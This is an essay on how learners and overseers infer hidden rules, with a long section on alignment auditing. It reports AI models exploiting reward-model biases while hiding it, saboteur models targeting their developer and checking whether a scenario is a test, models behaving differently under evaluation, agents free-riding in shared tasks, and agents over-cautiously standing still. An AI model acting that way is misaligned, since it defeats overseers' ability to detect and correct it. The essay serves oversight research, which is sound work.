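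Which rules are harder depends on how the network receives the board. The same problem arose with "crossed", the invented word that made Rule C short and Rule A long. Reading order is easy to see on a map, but a network given a list has to work it out from coordinates. A claim that one rule is harder than another for a language model therefore needs a description of what the model was shown. In NormGym, the model was shown a picture and text.

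Two kinds of rule were hardest either way. One requires the player to remove one red piece, then one black, one blue and one yellow, and then repeat the sequence. A rule that required all the red pieces first, then all the black ones, and so on, was much easier to learn. A player can apply that rule by looking at which colours are left, whereas the repeating sequence requires remembering the last move. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because filling the buckets in clockwise order also requires remembering the last move, and the networks learned that more easily. Mathew and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how abstract the relevant feature is.

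Experience also changes the order. The networks learned a combination of two rules much faster if they had just learned both parts separately. Learning only one part helped less, and learning an unrelated third rule in between removed much of the benefit. In terms of description length, a learner that already has a name for each part needs only a short description of the whole. Similarly, a newcomer who arrives directly from a village with Rule A might find Rule B easy.

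The most direct evidence on language models comes from tests in which they learn logical rules from examples in the prompt. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld reported in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) that models' accuracy correlated strongly with the length of the shortest logical formula for the concept. This matches the result of Feldman's amoeba experiment with people. It also has the same limitation, which is that the experimenters had already picked out the relevant features and labelled the examples, whereas a newcomer in the café first has to work out whether the norm concerns doors, turns, shirts or queues.

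### Newer models and rules of nature

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on a different kind of hidden rule, which describes how the world works and which nobody enforces. Five agents share a world for five trials of up to 400 steps, and the hidden rules stay the same throughout.

The two games separate problems that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's apple-eating agents faced at the same time. In the first, agents need a clean river and must discover which pairs of tools remove which waste. In the second, they need to leave enough apples for regrowth and must discover which colours and stages of ripeness give the highest rewards. The first game has about 58 million possible rule sets and the second about 60 million, so identifying one set in either game takes roughly 26 bits of information.

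Although the two hypothesis classes are almost the same size, agents found nearly all the tool pairs they would ever know in the first two trials but kept learning about apples through all five. Class size doesn't show which evidence a learner will collect. The likely reason for the difference is that agents gather evidence about apples whenever they eat, while testing an unfamiliar pair of tools takes time away from work that already earns rewards. An agent with one good tool can also leave the remaining waste to others.

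Knowing the rules did not make the agents cooperate. When all five agents ran on the same model, most teams left the cleaning to fewer and fewer members. One agent noted that it could rely on the others to clean while it harvested. Every team eventually ate its last apple, after which nothing could grow back. Teams of Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games and made the apples last much longer, because they worked out that waiting would earn them more.

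These agents did learn from watching each other. Opus 5.5 chose tools to complement those that others were using, and it noted which agents never cleaned. By contrast, Sol overlooked 173 moves by other agents in the café. The newer model may not be the reason for this difference, because Guo and colleagues gave their agents a written summary of what each of the others had last been doing. They also tried each model on only three sets of rules per game, so small differences between models mean little.

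What the agents learned from each other did not always benefit the group. When Guo and colleagues put five different models together, Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river and earned much less than it had among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained most. In the apple game, it noted that apples left to regrow mostly went to the other models, and it began to eat as fast as they did. An observer who saw it only in this mixed group would see it strip the trees and could not know that it lets them recover when it plays with copies of itself.

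## How overseers infer the rule an AI follows

To learn how Opus 5.5 treats copies of itself, an overseer could rerun the apple game with five copies. Overseers can usually choose the situations, repeat them as often as necessary and sometimes inspect the model's internal activity or training data. Fishers would not agree to this much testing and inspection. But the model may behave differently when someone is testing it.

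The hidden rule is whatever rule the trained model follows, which may not be the one its developers wanted. Researchers use auditing games to test whether an overseer could discover such a rule. They plant a rule in a model and challenge people or programs to identify it.

### One objective behind 52 habits

Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and are meant to predict what people prefer. They trained a language model on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, urge people to vote or use needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the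 four teams that investigated the model found its objective.

The complexity of this rule depends on the language used to state it, as it did with "crossed". The rule takes 52 entries to write as a list of habits, each with its own conditions, but it can also be written as a one-line objective: do whatever reward models score highly. That line is useful only to someone who knows what reward models are supposed to score highly, which this model had learned from the documents.

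An auditor who lists the model's habits will make different predictions about habits it has never practised than one who infers its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model and left five biases out of the examples that taught it to exploit biases. The model exploited those five too. It had read about them, so it didn't have to discover them, but an auditor who had only listed the practised habits would not have predicted that it would exploit them.

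Anyone who reads enough of the model's answers will notice the film recommendations, but the objective behind them is harder to see. In the replication, simple questioning methods almost never got the final model to mention reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature became active when the model exploited several very different biases, which suggests a common cause. But the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

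Language-model agents have also played the original game. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal features won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting internal features were key to winning, so conversation alone was probably not enough. Both percentages may be too high, because the researchers developed the agent on the same game they tested it on.

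### Fourteen short rules

Researchers can't learn which rules are hard to find by planting only one objective. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in four ways. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained, in one of two ways, not to confess to it.

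The auditor was a smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. Another model judged whether any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations.

| Planted behaviour | What triggers it | Success with conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | nothing in particular | reliable |
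| Cares about animals and withholds information from users who might harm them | the topic | 60 of 64 runs |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | a mistake by the user | 17 of 64 runs |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation | talk of specific legislation | 1 of 16 runs, on the easiest type of model |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers | who the user is | rare |

Each of these behaviours takes one sentence to describe, and none resembles Rule C. The success rates probably differ partly because some triggers come up in conversation more often than others. Users rarely mention, for example, that they work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. If one conversation in 200 triggers a rule, an auditor who holds 100 random conversations has a 61% chance of never seeing it triggered.

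Tools that helped the auditor think of the right trigger made a large difference. One tool had the audited model write the user's side of the conversation. The model with the bias towards Anthropic's researchers invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how the model treated such users. With this tool, the auditor identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

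The most successful tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied pieces of text, raised the overall success rate to 58%. Tools that inspected the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs, and on the models trained more strongly against confession, they did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. Inputs and outputs were therefore often enough to identify these simple rules. But an auditor who makes a model write a user's lines is collecting traces of its training rather than watching it act, and a newcomer in the village has no equivalent method.

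The auditor's success depended heavily on how the model had learned the rule. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same fourteen behaviours. Any study of rule complexity would therefore have to keep the training method fixed.

No published experiment appears to have varied the complexity of a planted rule while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could train copies of a model to follow disguised versions of Rules A and C, which forbid the same number of situations, and give an auditor the same tools and time for each. Before the audit, they would have to check that the copies had learned their rules equally well. Otherwise, an auditor's failure to find Rule C might only mean that the model didn't follow it.

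### Finding the topic and missing the rule

An auditor can identify what a rule is about and still get the rule wrong. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports tests in which an auditor read models' answers without being given a list of possible behaviours. Some of the models were "students" trained on another model's output. The auditor usually noticed that students of the animal-welfare model advocated for animals but missed that they withheld information from users who might do harm.

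The auditor also reported hidden rules in a model that had none. When instructions prevented an ordinary Llama model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor read 50 of its answers and correctly concluded that it had no hidden quirk only 8% of the time. It usually reported a goal of maximising user engagement. Under two other sets of instructions, it was right about half the time. *AuditBench* doesn't measure this error, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right. False alarms do matter to an overseer deciding whether to release a model.

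Different auditors can also reach different conclusions about the same model. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the measured rate of bad behaviour varied greatly depending on which auditor was paired with which target. For example, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 produced very different estimates of how often DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with harmful requests. Giving auditors extra material, such as transcripts of the target's earlier conversations, had no consistent effect. The paper recommends trying several auditors before starting a large study.

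Human judgement still helped in a test by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then spent up to two hours on the results and classified all five correctly.

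The automated auditor's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it did not show in the averages because all five models, including the harmless ones, often behaved erratically. The planted rule was again simple. Its main condition was whether the work was for Anthropic, though some sabotage spread to other coding tasks. Transcripts were enough to reveal the rule, but Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour.

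### Reconstructing the reward

Overseers look for a rule they can describe. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward that shaped the model's behaviour. This is easier with language models because the overseer can often compare a model's answers before and after training. *IR³* (2026) assumes that training multiplies an answer's probability by e^reward, up to a constant factor for each prompt. If training doubled the probability of one answer to a prompt and left another's unchanged, their rewards would differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. The method learns a reward function that can pick out the trained model's answer from several by the original model.

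*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) tested reward reconstruction on a very simple objective, avoiding toxic language, in two small models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then used the recovered rewards to train new models. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% under the recovered reward and to 6.7% under the original. The larger model's fell from 23.7% to about 22% under either reward. The similar results for the larger model are weak evidence, because neither reward changed its toxicity much.

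Joselowitz and colleagues knew in advance which property they were looking for, and they learned the reward from sentences already sorted into toxic and non-toxic. This is much easier than discovering an unknown rule, because an overseer who did not suspect that the rule involved, say, films or decimal places would not know how to sort the examples.

Even for this simple objective, the behaviour fit more than one reward, as the general results on ambiguity would predict. Eight of the recovered reward functions performed similarly well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a developer can choose whichever version suits the task. That may help with training a new model, but the developer's choice is not evidence of what the old model was pursuing.

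Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep track of the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features φ, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·φ. When the trained model's answer has features φ⁺ and the original model's has φ⁻, the probability that the first is the preferred one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻))),

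where α plays the same role as β in noisily rational choice. The weights θ start out with a wide distribution centred on zero, and Bou and colleagues update it as they see more pairs of answers.

They treat a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. But in this model, a correctly fitted distribution can only get narrower as pairs are added, whatever the pairs contain. It could narrow around the wrong answer if the features left out what drives the AI's choices, just as a learner who has never considered Rule B can become very sure of Rule A.

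Bou and colleagues therefore add two further checks. They test whether inserting irrelevant keywords makes the estimate less certain, as it should, and they train a new model on the inferred reward. They report that training on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. This second check can reveal a reward that produces the wrong behaviour, but it cannot distinguish between two rewards that produce the same behaviour in the tested conditions.

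### Writing the rule in words

A list of numerical weights is hard for an overseer to read. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), by Findeis and colleagues, takes pairs of answers in which somebody preferred one to the other and searches for a short "constitution", a list of at most n written principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible. A language model first proposes candidate principles. The algorithm then groups similar ones, keeps one from each group, tests these against the data and discards those that do badly.

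The limit n restricts complexity by capping the number of principles, but that number is only loosely related to how much someone must know to apply them. "Choose the more honest answer" is a single principle, yet a program without a language model's knowledge would need a very long description of honesty. As with the choice of basic facts, a rule's length depends on the vocabulary available, which here comes from the language model.

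A constitution that reproduces the choices may still give the wrong reasons for them. If longer answers are usually more thorough, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more thorough answer" will pick the same answer in most pairs. An overseer who has only the existing data may be unable to tell which rule the person follows, but one who can ask for new judgements could have the person choose between a long, empty answer and a short, thorough one.

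*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose possible biases of a reward model and repeatedly refine them. This method recovered known biases and found new ones. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Each of these biases depends on one property of the answer, so the real biases that researchers have put into words this way are about as simple as the planted rules.

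### Passing every test

An AI's behaviour can match a rule in every test even if the AI follows a different rule. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a fishing robot always follows Rule A or follows it only when an inspector is present. If the inspector stages all sixteen situations a hundred times each, the robot will behave the same way under both rules every time, because the inspector is present at every test.

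The watched version depends on a fifth fact, whether an inspector is present, so there are 32 situations, and the tests cover only the 16 with an inspector. The robot's rule could permit or forbid fishing in each of the other 16, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules fit all the results. Repeating the tests does not rule out any of them. If the missing fact had been whether the fisher was an elder, the inspector could have added some tests with elders. But every test involves an inspector, who can only try to remove the signs that it is a test.

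The watched version is as long as Rule B, so a preference for short rules again favours Rule A by 128 to 1 at the outset. But that preference assumes that training tends to produce short rules. If training rewarded every catch and penalised fishing at low stock only when somebody saw it, the watched version would have earned the robot more reward.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a model's behaviour can depend on any signal correlated with testing, a finite set of tests can only narrow its rule down to a group of rules that produce the same behaviour under those tests. This holds even if the model isn't strategic, since it may just have learned habits that fail to carry over to unfamiliar conditions. To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when a prompt explicitly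 signalled an evaluation but not when the same purpose was only implicit. Tests can still reveal violations, but passing them doesn't rule out violations elsewhere.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reaches a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. The goal is a kind of driving test that checks whether a robot's values fit a person's without trying to recover the values themselves. Suppose the robot always acts optimally for some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. If the tester can design the environments, observing the robot's policy in two of them is enough to verify its values across infinitely many others.

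This works because rationality and a fixed reward connect what the robot does in a test to what it would do elsewhere. That connection breaks if the features the tester considers leave out whether a tester is present. Brown and colleagues also show that exact verification is impossible for a tester who can only ask which action the robot would take. For example, a robot that is indifferent between a right and a wrong action might happen to choose the right one every time.

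### Recognising a test

How much this matters in practice depends partly on whether models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to do this for material from 13 benchmarks. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored above 0.75. *EvalDetectBench* also describes an earlier study of 1,000 transcripts, in which the best scores among nine leading models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents doing tasks.

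These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. Reading what models write is not a reliable way to find out, because models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

An overseer with access to a model's internal activity can check whether it distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six open models using linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to read one piece of information from a network's activity. In every model, a probe could separate the two kinds of prompt with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so this result doesn't show that the distinction affected the models' behaviour.

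If a model doesn't recognise every test, the overseer has some chance of seeing how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. A model that missed one test in ten would have an 88% chance of missing at least one of twenty unrelated tests. Similar tests would provide much less protection, since a model that recognised one would probably recognise the rest.

In a simulated task, an employee pressed one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models to release another AI model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the situation was real or a test. It then refused, as a harmless model should. An overseer who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the saboteur's favour.

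## Learning norms by asking, reading and using prior knowledge

A young newcomer to a village with Rule B can watch the harbour for years without discovering that the rule exempts elders, if the elders are all too frail to go out when the stock is low. She could find out in a minute by asking. People and AI systems can both learn norms by asking, by reading written rules and by using what they know about similar places, and they can hold off acting until they are sure.

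### Which question to ask

Suppose the newcomer has narrowed the candidates down to Rules A and B and thinks them equally likely. She can find out which is right by asking whether an elder may fish when the stock is low, because Rule A forbids it and Rule B permits it. Asking the same about a young fisher would not help, because both rules forbid it. A yes/no question is most informative when the learner considers both answers equally likely, and the answer then provides one bit. If she had favoured Rule A by 128 to 1, the question about the elder would provide only about a fifteenth of a bit on average, because she could already guess the answer.

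One general question can separate all three rules if Rule C is also a candidate, because a villager would answer "no" under Rule A, "yes" under Rule B and "it depends" under Rule C. General questions can save even more queries when a norm forbids just one sequence of ten yes/no acts. A learner who can only test particular sequences, as in Angluin's membership queries, may need 1,023 tests to find the forbidden one. A learner who can ask whether the first act in the forbidden sequence is a yes, then the second, and so on, needs ten questions.

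The value of an answer also depends on how the newcomer would use it. Suppose she is an elder, a trip at low stock gains her 2, and a violation loses her 4. If Rules A and B are equally likely, going out is worth 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 on average. If she asks first, half the time she learns that she may go and gains 2, so the answer is worth an average of 1 per low-stock morning. A young newcomer would stay ashore whatever the answer, so she needs it only before she scolds an elder.

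Villagers may answer wrongly, so a newcomer who strongly favours Rule A should ask several of them before giving it up. Even if they agree, they may all have got their opinion from the harbourmaster.

Villagers may also be unable to put a norm into words. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state precisely, from implicit ones, such as how far apart to stand in conversation. A newcomer will probably learn an implicit norm more easily by asking about particular cases than by asking for the rule.

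But asking can reveal norms that watching can't. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes Bicchieri's point that a norm may appear in people's shared beliefs even when they don't follow it. A visitor to the Ik might have learned about their norm of reciprocity by asking why they mended their roofs at night.

The two benchmarks for language-model newcomers don't test whether models ask good questions. The newcomer in the café can only move or wait. In the debate, Wynn and colleagues fixed how often the newcomer watched instead of taking part, and left it to future work to let the newcomer choose.

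### Reading the rule

A newcomer who reads "No fishing when the stock is low" on the harbour wall doesn't have to search through thousands of possible norms. In the café, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when Li and colleagues told it the norm.

But the notice leaves unclear how few fish count as low, or whether catching bait counts as fishing. Hadfield and colleagues argue that better drafting can't remove such gaps, because nobody can foresee every situation or work out the best response to each. People fill the gaps in a contract by appealing to laws and customs, but these have gaps too, since a rule general enough for everyone leaves particular cases open. In one example, a retailer tells an AI agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability. These instructions don't cover what the agent should do if it learns that many people on social media accuse a long-standing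 supplier of not paying taxes, or that a lower court has found the supplier guilty.

The village might also post a notice of Rule A but follow Rule B. A newcomer who is certain the notice is right will conclude that all the elders are breaking the rule. If she allows that the notice may not match practice, she will change her mind after seeing elders make a few trips that nobody objects to. Even if the notice is accurate, she still has to predict whether anyone will enforce it.

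### What pretraining supplies

A language model's training text describes many settings, such as harbours, libraries and queues, so the model can often predict a norm before it observes anyone following it. This helps most with norms that different communities share. Leibo and colleagues cite studies of moral dilemmas in which someone must decide whose lives to save. Most populations prefer to save more lives, but they differ in how they weigh young lives against old ones. In a new country, a model could fairly safely assume the preference for saving more lives, but it would have to learn how people there weigh age.

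Suppose a model is 95% sure that a fishing village bans fishing in the spawning season, and arrives in a village with Rule A. If seeing a spawning-season trip that nobody objects to is 10 times as likely without a ban as with one, two such trips are enough to reverse its belief. A wrong expectation therefore does little lasting harm if the model watches others and revises its beliefs. In the café, however, models learned little from seeing others comply.

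Norms can also change after a model's training ends. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority made up more than about 25% of the group.

Wynn and colleagues argue that norms vary too much and change too fast for pretrained knowledge to keep up. Their experiment can't show how serious this problem is, because they used invented norms to exclude that knowledge. The low scores in the debate probably understate how well the same models would do in an ordinary workplace, where many norms are familiar.

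### A theory in which people are pretrained too

Leibo and colleagues propose that people also rely on something like pretraining. They model a person as a network that has absorbed a culture and, like a language model, continues patterns. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She recalls that she is hungry and likes apples, predicts what someone like her would do next, and does it, so she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar effect, but it would come to mind in many more situations. She wouldn't need a memory to stop her from eating a plate, because the network has already learned that people don't eat plates.

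Alice can also ask herself questions before she acts. She might list her options, work out their consequences and pick the best option. In this theory, that is just one routine, which people learn to use where their culture considers it appropriate. A more basic routine ends with the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

In this model, explicit norms are memories that a person retrieves, while implicit norms become part of the network after many repetitions. This would explain how an old fisher can follow Rule B perfectly but struggle to explain it. The theory implies that a newcomer can act on a norm as soon as someone tells her, but will follow it automatically, even when distracted, only after long practice. It also predicts that academic disciplines will differ in what they accept as a good argument, just as cultures differ in manners.

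Leibo and colleagues argue for their theory by using it to explain known facts. They accept that rational-choice theories, in which people maximise some measure of value, can explain many of the same facts. They prefer their own theory because it is simpler and the modeller doesn't have to specify people's preferences in advance.

The theory is simpler only if a network trained on a whole culture counts as a single item, much as Rule C is short only in a language that has the word "crossed". Such a network might also reproduce almost any behaviour in its training data, which makes the theory hard to refute. One could test the theory by teaching people an arbitrary norm and distracting them at different stages of practice. If distraction impaired their ability to follow the norm as much after months of practice as on the first day, that would be evidence against the theory.

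### The dispute over the complexity of human values

How much a system can learn from human writing also matters in a long-running dispute about human values. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* describes the idea that an AI built to do the right thing without learning anything further from people would have to contain a large amount of information about what to value. That is, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. Many people add that values are fragile. *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post that questions this argument, summarises it as the claim that if our description of a good future were even slightly wrong, most futures that fit it would be worthless.

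Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is a wish to get your mother out of a burning building. If you wish only for her to be further from the building's centre, throwing her out would satisfy the wish.

Small omissions matter because a capable system searches for the plan with the highest score. Suppose a fishing robot scores 1,000 plans and gets 990 right. It gives the other ten the highest scores because they empty the neighbours' nets, which nobody thought to rule out. The robot would pick a harmful plan 1% of the time if it chose at random, but it will pick one every time if it chooses the plan with the highest score.

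Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, replied that language models had made part of this problem easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, not what they literally said. Barnett argued that people could now ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. A robot that checked its plans with such a model would probably learn that it shouldn't empty the neighbours' nets, even though nobody had thought to mention them. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that Yudkowsky had expected AI never to understand them.

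So far, the two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky's claim concerns an AI that learns nothing further from people, while GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Once such a model exists, "ask it what is good" is a very short instruction. A critic in the discussion of Barnett's post objected that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is just as short but doesn't solve the problem. Others replied that a person on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system's own reasoning.

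Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thinks the hard part is getting values into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions, and that complexity makes this harder because there is more to get right. He and Nate Soares have since argued that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, because many different goals could lead it to play a friendly role.

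In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence we reasonably assume otherwise. They also argue that training shapes motives predictably, just as someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that the model's good behaviour generalises, as a person's would.

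The comparison with the colleague relies on our long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. We have much less experience with AI systems. Good behaviour is also weak evidence if a system with bad aims would behave the same way, like the fisher who stays ashore to get a licence. But this doesn't show that such systems are common, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for evidence that they are.

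A robot might know that emptying a neighbour's nets is wrong and still do it when nobody is looking. A robot that leaves the nets alone out of concern for the neighbour might still be unable to work out the norms of a village it has never read about. GPT-4's answers were good evidence that it knew many common values, and its everyday conduct was some evidence that these values also guided its behaviour. Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's post, accepts that current models care about people's preferences but asks whether powerful models would do so robustly, in new situations and under strong pressure to optimise.

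None of this shows that a model can learn a new community's norms. The person who grew up condemning interest may move to a town where everyone charges it. Even the best model failed nearly half of its tests in the café, three years after GPT-4 was giving sensible answers to ordinary moral questions. Leibo holds that conventions, norms and institutions cause people's personal values. If he is right, even a perfect description of those values would go out of date as institutions changed, and a system that relied on it would have to keep learning.

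### Acting before the rule is certain

A system often has to act while several rules are still possible. One cautious approach is to do only what all of them permit. If Rules A, B and C all remain, the newcomer can fish in only four of the sixteen situations, when the stock is healthy and an even number of the other three facts hold. If the true norm is Rule B, which permits fishing in twelve situations, she doesn't fish in two thirds of the situations where she could have.

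She can give up less by considering how likely each rule is. If a trip gains her 2 and a violation loses her 4, going out is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is below one half. If a violation loses her 200, the chance has to be below 1%. The result depends on how accurate her probabilities are, and neither approach protects her from a norm she hasn't considered.

Too much caution can make a system useless. In the café, the networks that Li and colleagues trained with penalties avoided violations largely by standing still.

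Doing nothing can also be a violation. A fisher who has borrowed a net breaks the village's rule by leaving it in his shed. If the retailer's agent stops buying from the accused supplier as a precaution, it imposes a sanction, perhaps on an innocent firm. In such cases, the agent would do better to ask somebody first.

### Institutions that machines can consult

Hadfield and colleagues propose institutions that could answer such questions. In their account, a stable social order needs members who share a classification of acts as punishable or not, and who punish accordingly. In a small group, this classification may exist only in what people do and believe. Larger groups run into more gaps and disagreements, and need something like a court to resolve them. AI agents would need an equivalent they could consult while working.

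They call these bodies Model Specification Institutions. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down a community's standards and produce examples for training. An online service would judge new cases, either by referring them to a human jury or by predicting the jury's verdict, with regular checks against real verdicts. For example, a retailers' association could adopt the standard that agents must not give in to political pressure when choosing suppliers. An agent could infer that it shouldn't drop a supplier for opposing an official's re-election. If the official instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent might have to ask.

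Hadfield and colleagues also define competence for an agent that enters a community without knowing its classification, its sanctions or how its members behave. The agent is ε-competent if, across the range of communities it might enter, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew all this from the start. If an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it, ε can't be zero.

An agent can be competent in this sense without respecting the norm. Suppose a forbidden fishing trip gains 2, and the village catches half of all offenders and imposes a sanction worth 3. The expected sanction is 1.5, which is less than the gain, so a competent agent might still go. Hadfield and colleagues therefore define compliance separately, as following the community's classification even when punishment is unlikely. They measure it by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would in equilibrium.

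They expect competent agents and these institutions to reinforce each other, because the institutions make norms easier to predict and the agents' responses give people a reason to comply. They also conjecture that human communities have enough in common, including their many rules, for agents to become highly competent. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a separate agenda, makes a related prediction, warning that agents blind to norms could wear away the informal understandings on which social order depends.

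Hadfield and colleagues offer definitions and proposals but no experiments. The café and the debate test one part of the agenda, learning a norm from behaviour and sanctions, and the models often failed at it. Neither tests whether an agent knows when to consult an institution, or whether the answers would improve its behaviour. The predicted jury verdicts would also be least reliable in unusual cases, where agents would most need to ask.

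Under the agenda, AI agents would also help punish violators, for example by refusing to deal with firms that break the law. If agents replaced human customers and didn't do this, firms would have less reason to comply. But an agent must have learned a norm accurately before it punishes anyone for breaking it, and the models in the café often inferred rules that didn't exist.

A service that explains exactly which acts people punish would also help an agent that cares only about avoiding punishment. Wynn and colleagues warn that models good at picking up implicit conventions could more easily conform deceptively and manipulate online groups. Even if a community answered every question about its norms, it would still need to find out how the agent behaves when it expects nobody to check.
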